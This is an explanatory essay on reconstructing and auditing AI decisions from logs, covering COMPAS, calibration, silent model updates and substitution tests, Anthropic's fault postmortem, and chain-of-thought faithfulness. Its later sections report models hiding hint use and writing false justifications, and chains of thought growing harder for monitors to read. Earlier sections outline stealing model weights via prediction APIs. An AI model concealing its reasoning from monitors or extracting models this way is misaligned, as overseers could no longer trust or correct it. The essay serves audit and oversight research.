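The model processes an input the same way whether it comes from a real applicant or is typed by an investigator. This is why comparing the applicant with her twin could establish the role of her late payments. But the conditions matter because if the bank sent branch customers to version 3.2 and online customers to version 3.3 without recording who got which version, a difference that seemed to come from the customers' data might come from the versions instead.

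The equation can't be used for combinations that never occurred. The log contains no outcomes for the high earner from another postcode, so the left-hand side can't be calculated. This is a failure of positivity, the condition that every combination one wants to compare must have some chance of appearing in the data. D'Amour and colleagues also attribute underspecification to a lack of positivity. The obvious solution is to try the missing combinations on the model itself. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least this much access, partly because it lets them test situations that have not yet arisen.

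Inputs that the log leaves out cause confounding. Suppose the bank's model also receives a fraud warning from a credit agency, but the log omits it. Of 100 applicants with late payments, 80 have the warning, and of 100 applicants without late payments, 20 have it. The model ignores late payments and refuses only the applicants who have the warning. The log will show that the bank refused 80% of the people with late payments and 20% of the others, but deleting every late payment from the inputs would not change any decision.

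Designers can't easily prevent such omissions, because they can log only what they expect and can observe. Kacianka and colleagues warn that anything designers leave out may create spurious relationships in a causal account. With a language model, the omitted input might be the system prompt or a retrieved document.

Karimi (2026) argues more broadly in *Position* that explaining AI always requires a causal model of the relevant system. For an AI model that turns inputs X into outputs Y, he says, observational data yield P(Y | X), which may reflect only an association. A hidden factor might affect both X and Y (confounding), Y might cause X, or the two might influence each other in a loop. He concludes that we cannot calculate the effect of setting X without knowing the causal structure.

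This argument doesn't work if Y is the model's output and the log holds the whole input, X. A hidden factor can then affect Y only through X, and an output can't cause the input it was computed from. A loop can form over several runs, for example if a refusal worsens an applicant's credit record and so lowers her next score. But in each run the model still computes its output from a complete input, and the log holds both. Karimi says the structure is missing, but in this case it is known, because engineers built the system to compute Y from X. His own account of a neural network without randomness treats the input as given and computes the layers and output from it, so it includes no hidden factor that affects the output directly.

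His warning does apply when part of the input is missing from the log, or when Y stands for something in the world, such as whether the applicant repays. He is also right that different causal models can fit the same observations, as the income and postcode rules do. And he usefully distinguishes changing a number in the model's input from changing a person's life. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, her income rises, but her time in the job falls from 14 months to zero. Even a perfect account of how the model responds to income alone would not be enough for her to decide whether to move.

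### The COMPAS dispute

Coinciding features and missing inputs are both central to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Courts in the United States use it, but its maker, Northpointe, has not published the full formula. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, written for the news organisation ProPublica, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the following two years. They also used regression, a method that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. Race still predicted the score after they allowed for age, criminal history and sex, and they concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

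Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reanalysed ProPublica's data, together with some probation records from the county, and reached a different conclusion. They first examined age, which contributes linearly to the score according to Northpointe's documentation. They reasoned that at almost every age, the data should include someone with the lowest possible risk on everything else. The lowest score at each age should then reflect the contribution of age alone. These scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that, so the contribution of age was not linear.

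They subtracted this curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race. For the general risk score, their most accurate method had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. Because including race reduced the error so little, they suggested that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. They objected that ProPublica's regression had wrongly assumed a linear effect of age. Black defendants in the county tended to be younger than white ones, so part of the effect of age can look like an effect of race if a regression models age too crudely.

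This is good evidence that ProPublica's regression did not prove racial bias in COMPAS, but much weaker evidence that there is none. COMPAS draws on 137 items from a questionnaire, and Rudin and colleagues were missing many of them, including all 12 on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. If answers about finding well-paid work raise the score, and if black defendants find it harder to get such work, COMPAS could disadvantage them without using race. Predicting the scores almost as well without race doesn't rule this out. The age curve also relies on an assumption that the researchers could only partly check, and they say nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses.

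ProPublica had also found that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about black and white defendants. A log combined with later outcomes can establish a difference like that, even if people disagree about whether it is unfair. The records could not show how race came to be associated with the scores. Rudin and colleagues mention a more cautious approach by Fisher and others, who considered all the models that imitate COMPAS well and looked for those that depend most and least on race. This gives a range of possible answers, and its width shows how much the records leave undetermined.

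The missing formula also mattered to people who had found an error in their own data. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after the authorities had denied him parole. He could point to the wrong entry but could not show that it had affected his score, so he could not get the decision changed.

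## What do confidence scores and version numbers add?

The bank's log entry has a score, 0.54, and a version number, 3.2, as well as the decision. The score shows how close the decision was, which an approval or refusal alone doesn't. For some kinds of model, a handful of scores is enough to work out every weight. The version number should show which model made each decision, but when a firm rents its model from someone else, the number can stay the same while the system changes.

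### From weighted sum to score

Suppose version 3.2 is a logistic model, the simple kind that adds up weighted inputs and a constant, b. It converts this sum, z, into a score, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Anyone who has the score can reverse the conversion:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of repayment, so statisticians call z the log-odds. The applicant's score of 0.54 corresponds to a z of 0.16. If she would have scored 0.63 without her two late payments, z would have been 0.53, so the late payments lowered it by 0.37. Two late payments lower z by the same amount for everyone, but their effect on the score varies, and an applicant at 0.98 would drop only to 0.97.

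A model that chooses between several classes computes one sum for each class and applies a function called softmax:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₖ)

A system that reads chest X-rays might produce sums of 2, 1 and 0 for "healthy", "pneumonia" and "COVID-19", which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Sums of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between the sums matter. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, the system would divide that total among its three classes even if someone gave it an X-ray of a knee.

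A language model applies softmax to its whole vocabulary each time it chooses a token (a word or part of a word). The operator can first divide the sums by a number called the temperature; a low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.36, which may just mean that there were other ways to phrase it.

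### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted outcome happens. Of the applicants who score 0.9, about 90% should repay. To check this, the bank needs to know whether each applicant repaid as well as what they scored, so it can check only the loans it approved.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The bank would sort its borrowers into bands by score, find the gap between the average score and the repayment rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of borrowers in the band. Suppose one band has 200 borrowers with an average score of 0.9, of whom 84% repaid, and another has 100 borrowers with an average score of 0.7, of whom 70% repaid. The gaps are 6 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 4 percentage points.

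Calibration is a property of groups. If 80% of borrowers repay, a model that gives everyone 0.80 is perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing between them. Nor does calibration show how a model reached any particular score. Take two applicants to a logistic model with b = 0:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution of income to z | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Contribution of time in job to z | −0.8 | 1.8 |
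| z | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score without the contribution of income | 0.31 | 0.86 |

Both applicants score 0.90, but the first applicant's score depends almost entirely on her income and the second's on his long employment. The log would contain their incomes and scores, but not how much each factor contributed.

Similarly, a model might give one chest X-ray a score of 0.9 for COVID-19 because of signs of disease, and another the same score because of the radiographer's marker. Both scores may be well calibrated as long as the marker correlates with the diagnosis.

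### Confidence in language models

In a language model's log, "confidence" could mean the probability of the tokens in the answer or a figure the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other. Users mostly see the written figure, which is itself generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out. It may reflect how people express confidence more than how often the model is right.

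In small models, the written confidence figure can be almost useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights reported near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they were correct. The spread of the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better. However, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes overconfidence in both written figures and token probabilities.

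The evidence is mixed on whether logs should simply record token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Tian and others in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, and a 2024 study by Ni and others in which token probabilities did better on less common questions. It then shows that which of the two does better can depend on the method of measurement, even for the same answers. An entry reading "confidence: 0.9" is therefore hard to interpret unless the log also records where the number came from.

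*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers collected several answers to each question, took the most common one and averaged the confidence that the model had stated with it. The calibration error was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these figures to 9.7 and 18.2, but an error of 18 points on unfamiliar questions is still a serious problem for anyone investigating an unusual case.

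### Solving for the weights

Logistic models are the case where scores explain a great deal. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that every exact score provides a linear equation:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

A model with d features has d weights and one constant, b, so there are d + 1 unknowns. An investigator can therefore find all of them from d + 1 records, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. With two features, three records are enough:

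| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | Log-odds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ = −1 |

The investigator can now calculate the score for any input. For (1, 1) the log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0, so the score is 0.5, even though no record has that input. The bank's entry has five inputs, so if version 3.2 is logistic and uses them unchanged, the investigator could use six suitable entries with exact scores to work out whether the applicant would have got the loan without her late payments.

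Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the recovered models agreed with the originals on every input they tested. They also recovered a handwritten-digit classifier from Amazon's machine-learning service, using 650 queries that cost seven cents in total.

They wanted to show how easily someone could steal a model, so they chose their own inputs. An investigator with a log can use only the inputs already recorded. In the earlier example, where every applicant had either both a high income and a favoured postcode or neither, exact scores would not have shown how much each factor counted. Suppose applicants with both score 0.731 and those with neither score 0.269. Then b is −1 and the two weights add up to 2, but all of that 2 could come from income, all of it from postcode, or some from each.

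The investigator also needs to know what the model does to the inputs before weighting them. Amazon's service first sorted some numbers into bands, and Tramèr and colleagues had to find the bands' edges by varying the inputs until the output changed.

Rounding makes the equations less exact, especially near 0 and 1. A logged score of 0.50 could be anything from 0.495 to 0.505, which puts z between −0.02 and 0.02. A logged score of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which puts z between 4.2 and 5.3. More records can narrow the range. In the tests on models with several classes, rounding to two or three decimal places made recovery less accurate, but rounding to four or five did not.

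If the log has only yes/no decisions, each record shows just which side of the cut-off the sum fell on. With the cut-off at z = 0, doubling b and all the weights would leave every decision unchanged, so we can't work out their size from the log. The best method for recovering a logistic model's decision rule from decisions alone needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. It worked by choosing inputs very close to the cut-off, and a log may contain few of those.

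Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations aren't linear, and a program solving them may find only an approximate solution. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 20 intermediate numbers and 2,225 weights and constants. After 1,112 queries, their copy agreed with it on 98.2% of ordinary test cases but only 94.3% of random inputs. After 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. However, the network was tiny compared with a language model, whose logs cover a minute fraction of the possible inputs.

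Scores can also reveal information about decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of questions. Every applicant who reaches the same final branch gets the same score. In a tree trained on German credit data, all but two of the 26 final branches had a unique combination of decision and score, so these outputs usually identified an applicant's branch. Researchers still had to vary the inputs to find out which questions led there. Someone with only a log can't vary the inputs and can only look for what applicants with the same score had in common.

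### What a version number identifies

Version numbers allow before-and-after comparisons. Suppose the supplier runs the refused applicant's data through version 3.3, which gives her a score of 0.61. If nothing else has changed, the update would have turned her refusal into an approval. This comparison shows the effect of the update as a whole, but it can't separate the effects of new training data and new settings if the update included both. It also assumes that "3.2" and "3.3" each refer to one fixed model.

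Firms that use another company's language model often can't assume that the model stays the same. They typically reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and name the model in each request. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts the name gpt-4o, an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer model, with gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which refers to one snapshot. If a log contains only the alias, an investigator can't tell from the log when the model changed.

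*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers. All of them offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a name that users could pin to a particular snapshot. Only two published a central list of the snapshots that their aliases currently pointed to. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times.

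Even specialists can disagree about whether a model name refers to a fixed version. *Silent Updates* treats the Anthropic model name claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic documents undated names in the Claude 4.6 generation as fixed snapshots.

A fixed snapshot may not be enough either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias*, a study of bias in moral judgements, found that one component of the bias halved even though the model's name had not changed, while a related component stayed exactly the same. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because users have no setting that controls the provider's serving software, which runs the model and returns its answers. It recommends recording the date of each test as well as the model's name.

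An outsider also cannot easily say what caused such a change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) sets out to repeat a fairness audit on the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 with identical prompts, to see whether the effects of a founder's sex, origin and university on the model's answers have changed. The researchers cannot see what is running under that name, so they treat any difference only as a change in the answers returned under it. This snapshot was the only one of the four models in their first audit still available under the same name for the second.

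Changes like this seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Researchers requested the probability of a single token from each endpoint every hour, and in just over four months they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download the weights. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

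### Tests for substituted models

An open-weight model at least gives outsiders something to compare with. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a provider and from the published weights, and checked whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same model. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the texts matched. If S is the average similarity, P the published model and Q the provider's, the distance between them is

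S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 S(P, Q)

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers from the same set, and the distance should be close to zero.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models at a median rate of 77.4%. The alterations included watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in the text) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, some by as much as an entirely different model would. The test could not show whether the cause was quantization, watermarking or a mistake in the settings. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that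 Together did not see the results before publication.

A provider that wanted to cheat could make detection much harder by mixing answers from a quantized model with genuine ones, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) did in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* When a fifth of the answers came from the quantized model, the test by Gao and colleagues flagged the mixture hardly more often than it would have flagged an honest provider. Asking the model about its size or precision did not help, because it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Token probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but only some providers reveal them, and the auditor still needs a reference copy of the model. Exact comparison failed even with random sampling switched off. None of the providers' answers exactly matched the local copy's, probably because of differences in hardware arithmetic and software.

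*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with the further difficulty that honest providers also choose different temperatures and add their own instructions to prompts. Its test adjusts the temperature to fit the whole batch of answers, then counts those that would still be very surprising if the advertised model had written them. When a substitute model wrote 10% of 200 answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected nothing in the main comparison after the researchers calibrated them to tolerate variation among honest providers. But the new test also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform.

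This test needs only prompts, answers and the advertised model's weights, so an investigator could in principle apply it to an old log. It might show that some of 200 answers came from another model, but not which model produced a particular answer. Outsiders can't run it for proprietary models such as GPT-5 because they don't have the weights.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, their term for unofficial services that resell access to such models. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares the style of a model's answers with that of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash was right 83.8% of the time through the official API, but about 37% through the resellers. A researcher's log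 would have contained the official model name in both cases. Zhang and colleagues add that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model ran but doesn't prove it.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A provider can also accidentally serve bad answers under the correct model name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and early September of that year. Anthropic had an interest in denying that it had deliberately reduced quality, but its account is unusually detailed.

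The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same servers, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

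A second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the answer. A log of token probabilities might have made the error look like a confident choice, because the probability could have been high exactly where the answer went wrong.

The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

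A customer's log could have shown the correct model name throughout all three faults. To identify the affected requests, an investigator would have needed to know which servers handled each request and what software they were running. Even Anthropic, which controlled those servers, struggled to trace the faults. They overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, and the company's usual tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that this fault had affected the Haiku 3.5 model but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it removed the change as a precaution.

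## Do a model's written reasons explain its behaviour?

Suppose the bank replaces version 3.2 with a language model that reads each application and recommends a decision. The log now has an extra field, where the model has written that two late payments in two years suggest trouble managing debt. This correctly explains the decision to the applicant only if the late payments made the difference, and the model could have written the same sentence even if they hadn't.

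A log can contain two kinds of written reasons. The first is a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones. The second is an explanation that someone requests afterwards, for example by asking the model why it recommended a refusal.

A model's written reasons don't show the computation that produced them. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token results from a pass through all its layers. A 300-token chain of thought records the results of 300 passes but none of the activations behind them.

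Still, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model processes it when computing later tokens. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the written text, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains. The model must therefore use the text as working memory for a long enough series of steps that each depend on the last, but it can complete a short series entirely in its activations.

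*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information can pass from the prompt to the answer, either through the chain of thought or directly. If it takes the direct route, the chain of thought may look plausible and agree with the answer without representing the computation that produced it. Both routes could operate in one loan decision, where the late payments affect the answer through the chain of thought and the applicant's postcode affects it directly.

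An explanation requested after a decision can't have affected it. The model generates the explanation from the application, the recommendation and the question, and late payments would sound like a good reason for a refusal whatever had caused it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that such explanations reflect genuine introspection, and notes that they can vary between runs on the same input. Asking for an explanation along with the answer can also make the answer less accurate, so a bank that adds this request to its prompt may change the decisions it wants to understand.

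Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its behaviour. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), 16 of 42 medical AI papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems presented chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable.

### The hint test

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer. To check this, researchers need to know at least one real influence, so they add one to the prompt. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Turpin's team added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought.

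Anthropic's researchers extended the test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using six kinds of hints and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Young repeated it on 12 open-weight models in four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to that answer.
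4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought passes step 4. Young reports that the rate in Anthropic's study was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful texts were longer than the faithful ones, so the detail in an explanation did not indicate that it was complete. In a further experiment, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026).

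Young collected 10,276 switched answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
| --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
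| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These percentages depend partly on how they were measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the provider may have updated the model. For Qwen3.5-27B, changing only the method of classifying the texts moved the rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. The tests establish that chains of thought omit real influences, but an investigator couldn't apply these rates to her own log.

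Young also searched for keywords in the chains of thought and the final answers separately. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, against 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets the gap as systematic suppression, which seems too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway and a keyword search counts even a passing mention. But a log that stores only final answers would lose most of these references.

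Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) because a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. A model might see a hint for answer C, write three arguments for C and then choose C because of those arguments. The test would count the text as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the text contributed to the answer. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

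This is a fair objection to dismissing those texts as decoration. It helps less when someone is investigating a decision, because they would read three arguments for C and never learn that the model had started from a hint.

Another kind of test changes the model's written reasoning instead of the prompt. Young describes work in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. This method shows whether an answer depended on its chain of thought, but not whether the chain of thought left something out.

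### Influences in ordinary use

Chains of thought can also mislead when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin et al. (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), a fuller version of the study, reports that this was fairly rare. But someone who saw only one of the two answers in a log could find its reasoning sound.

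*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that affect language models' decisions about loans, jobs and university places but don't appear in the models' stated reasons. Across seven models, the search found biases that researchers had already identified by hand, such as gender and race, and new ones, such as English proficiency and the formality of the writing. So the bank's model might mark an applicant down for an informal covering note but mention only her late payments in its reasons.

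Whether a model's written reasons reveal an influence also depends on where the influence comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about a user's preferences and then asking for an opinion. In one case, the model saw signs of the user's politics and then had to comment on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The same information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had just looked it up. The researchers then checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

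With every model, the chain of thought recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool. Among answers that followed the preference, the gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The chain of thought also recorded the decision less often when the preference came from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when it came from a plain summary, even when models had rated the two as about equally clear. The standard was strict, since mentioning the user's emails did not count unless the text also stated an intention to tailor the answer.

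Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every piece of information to its source. The gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the chains of thought became less complete about the user's messages. A firm whose assistant reads emails or retrieved documents therefore can't assume that such an instruction will make its logs more complete.

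### When the text is informative

The hints in these tests are mostly simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. A model's written reasoning is much more informative on harder tasks. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that people should treat a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. METR gave models maths problems that they could not solve on their own, along with a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues took work to decipher, such as an email exchange that gave the answer as four more than the solution to a brainteaser.

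METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without a chain of thought. It found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the main steps of the calculation nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient, because a text that included the steps would pass even if it attributed the calculation to a dream. When METR required the text to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues consistently.

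METR then gave a second model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. That is impressive, but rare cases would still be hard to tell apart from false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 logged answers had depended on a clue, the second model would flag about 99 of them and about 376 others, so nearly four in five flags would be false.

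The detector did almost as well when the clue was trivial. Detection was probably easier here than it would be for loans, because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a proper solution. A model may need no written reasoning to refuse a loan based on five fields, and either a refusal or an approval would look ordinary.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguish between a model's need to reason in writing and its tendency to do so. When a task is too hard without written reasoning, the text must contain some of the information the model uses, but people may not understand it, and other relevant reasoning may be missing. When a task doesn't require written reasoning, a reader relies on the model's tendency to write its reasoning down anyway, which can change with training. They still recommend monitoring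 chains of thought, because models that misbehave often write about it openly.

OpenAI has measured how useful the text is in practice. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) and the accompanying paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as how well a monitor, typically another language model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. The researchers used 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some resembled the hint test. In others, experts listed the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to work out which one the model had used.

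In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and outputs. Longer chains of thought were generally more informative. But monitorability was very low in one test of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user.

OpenAI's researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint. The new chain of thought before each reply gave monitors more information than the reply itself. An investigator who can still question the model therefore has reason to save both its explanations and the chains of thought that precede them.

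These results are a year old, and newer models may be harder to monitor. In 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, did not materially reduce monitorability in the two training runs it studied. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what they write in one. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, though it calls both measures imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute draws a similar conclusion from its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

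A model's written reasons can even make a reviewer worse at spotting violations. Exame reports that in one of the institute's simulations, a reviewing model missed more violations when it received the full chain of thought along with the record of actions. The cause is unknown.

### Reasoning that customers don't receive

A company that rents a language model may never get the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what the main providers offered in May 2026:

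| Provider | What customers can get |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A summary, and the number of reasoning tokens |
| Anthropic | The full text, a summary or nothing, with defaults that vary by model |
| Google | Reasoning text in its web console, and an encrypted signature for programs that call the model |

A summary of the model's reasoning is also generated text, and it can leave out the sentence that mattered. If the model wrote that the applicant's postcode was "a concern" and then discussed her debts for a page, a summary might mention only the debts. The number of reasoning tokens shows only how much the model wrote. A bank can't learn anything about the reasoning from an encrypted signature it can't decrypt.

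The bank could ask its supplier for the original text, if the supplier has kept it. The AI Act requires the bank to keep only the logs under its control, which are unlikely to include text it never received. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid the problem by saving everything the model writes.

Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend making all reasoning visible. Users could spot and report problems, but developers might then train models to write reasoning that looks safe, to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment. That would make the reasoning in the logs less informative, even though there would be more of it.

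### Using the text as evidence

An investigator who has the text can learn most from specific statements that she can check elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that it is transferring money because of an instruction on a website. If the log also contains the web page, she can look for the instruction there. Similarly, if the bank's model mentions the applicant's postcode, which should not have been in its input, she has reason to search the prompt and retrieved documents for it, although the mention doesn't prove that the postcode changed the decision.

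It is much riskier to infer anything from what a chain of thought leaves out. The tests with hints and tool results show that a factor can change an answer without being mentioned, so a chain of thought that never refers to the postcode doesn't show that the model ignored it. An omission is stronger evidence when the model could not have completed the task without writing out its reasoning. Researchers with access to the model's activations can also compare them with the text.

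An explanation requested after the model has answered can still be useful if it helps predict the model's answers in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging explanations by having an observer guess the model's answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without it. The paper finds that models' explanations do improve these guesses, which would be unlikely if they were all invented.

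The investigator can also derive a prediction from the bank's new log entry. If the two late payments led to the refusal, the model should recommend approval for an otherwise identical application without them. The investigator can test this only if the bank or its supplier can still run the model.

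## What must be kept to repeat a past decision?

An investigator must be able to repeat the refusal before she can test whether the late payments led to it. If the model gives a different answer when she replays the application unchanged, she will struggle to interpret what happens when she removes the late payments. Stoica and colleagues described recording a computation and faithfully replaying it as one ingredient of explainable decisions.

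### What fixes an output

In the formula Y = f(x, w, s, r), the output Y depends on the input x, the weights w, the rest of the system s and chance r. To repeat a language model's past decision, at least eight things must be kept.

| Keep | What happens without it |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | Nobody can run the original model, and its successor may decide differently |
| Preprocessing code or tokenizer | The same application reaches the model as different numbers |
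| Full prompt, including the system prompt | The model receives different instructions |
| Retrieved documents | A new search may find other documents, or edited versions |
| Tool responses | A new call returns today's data, and may repeat an action such as a payment |
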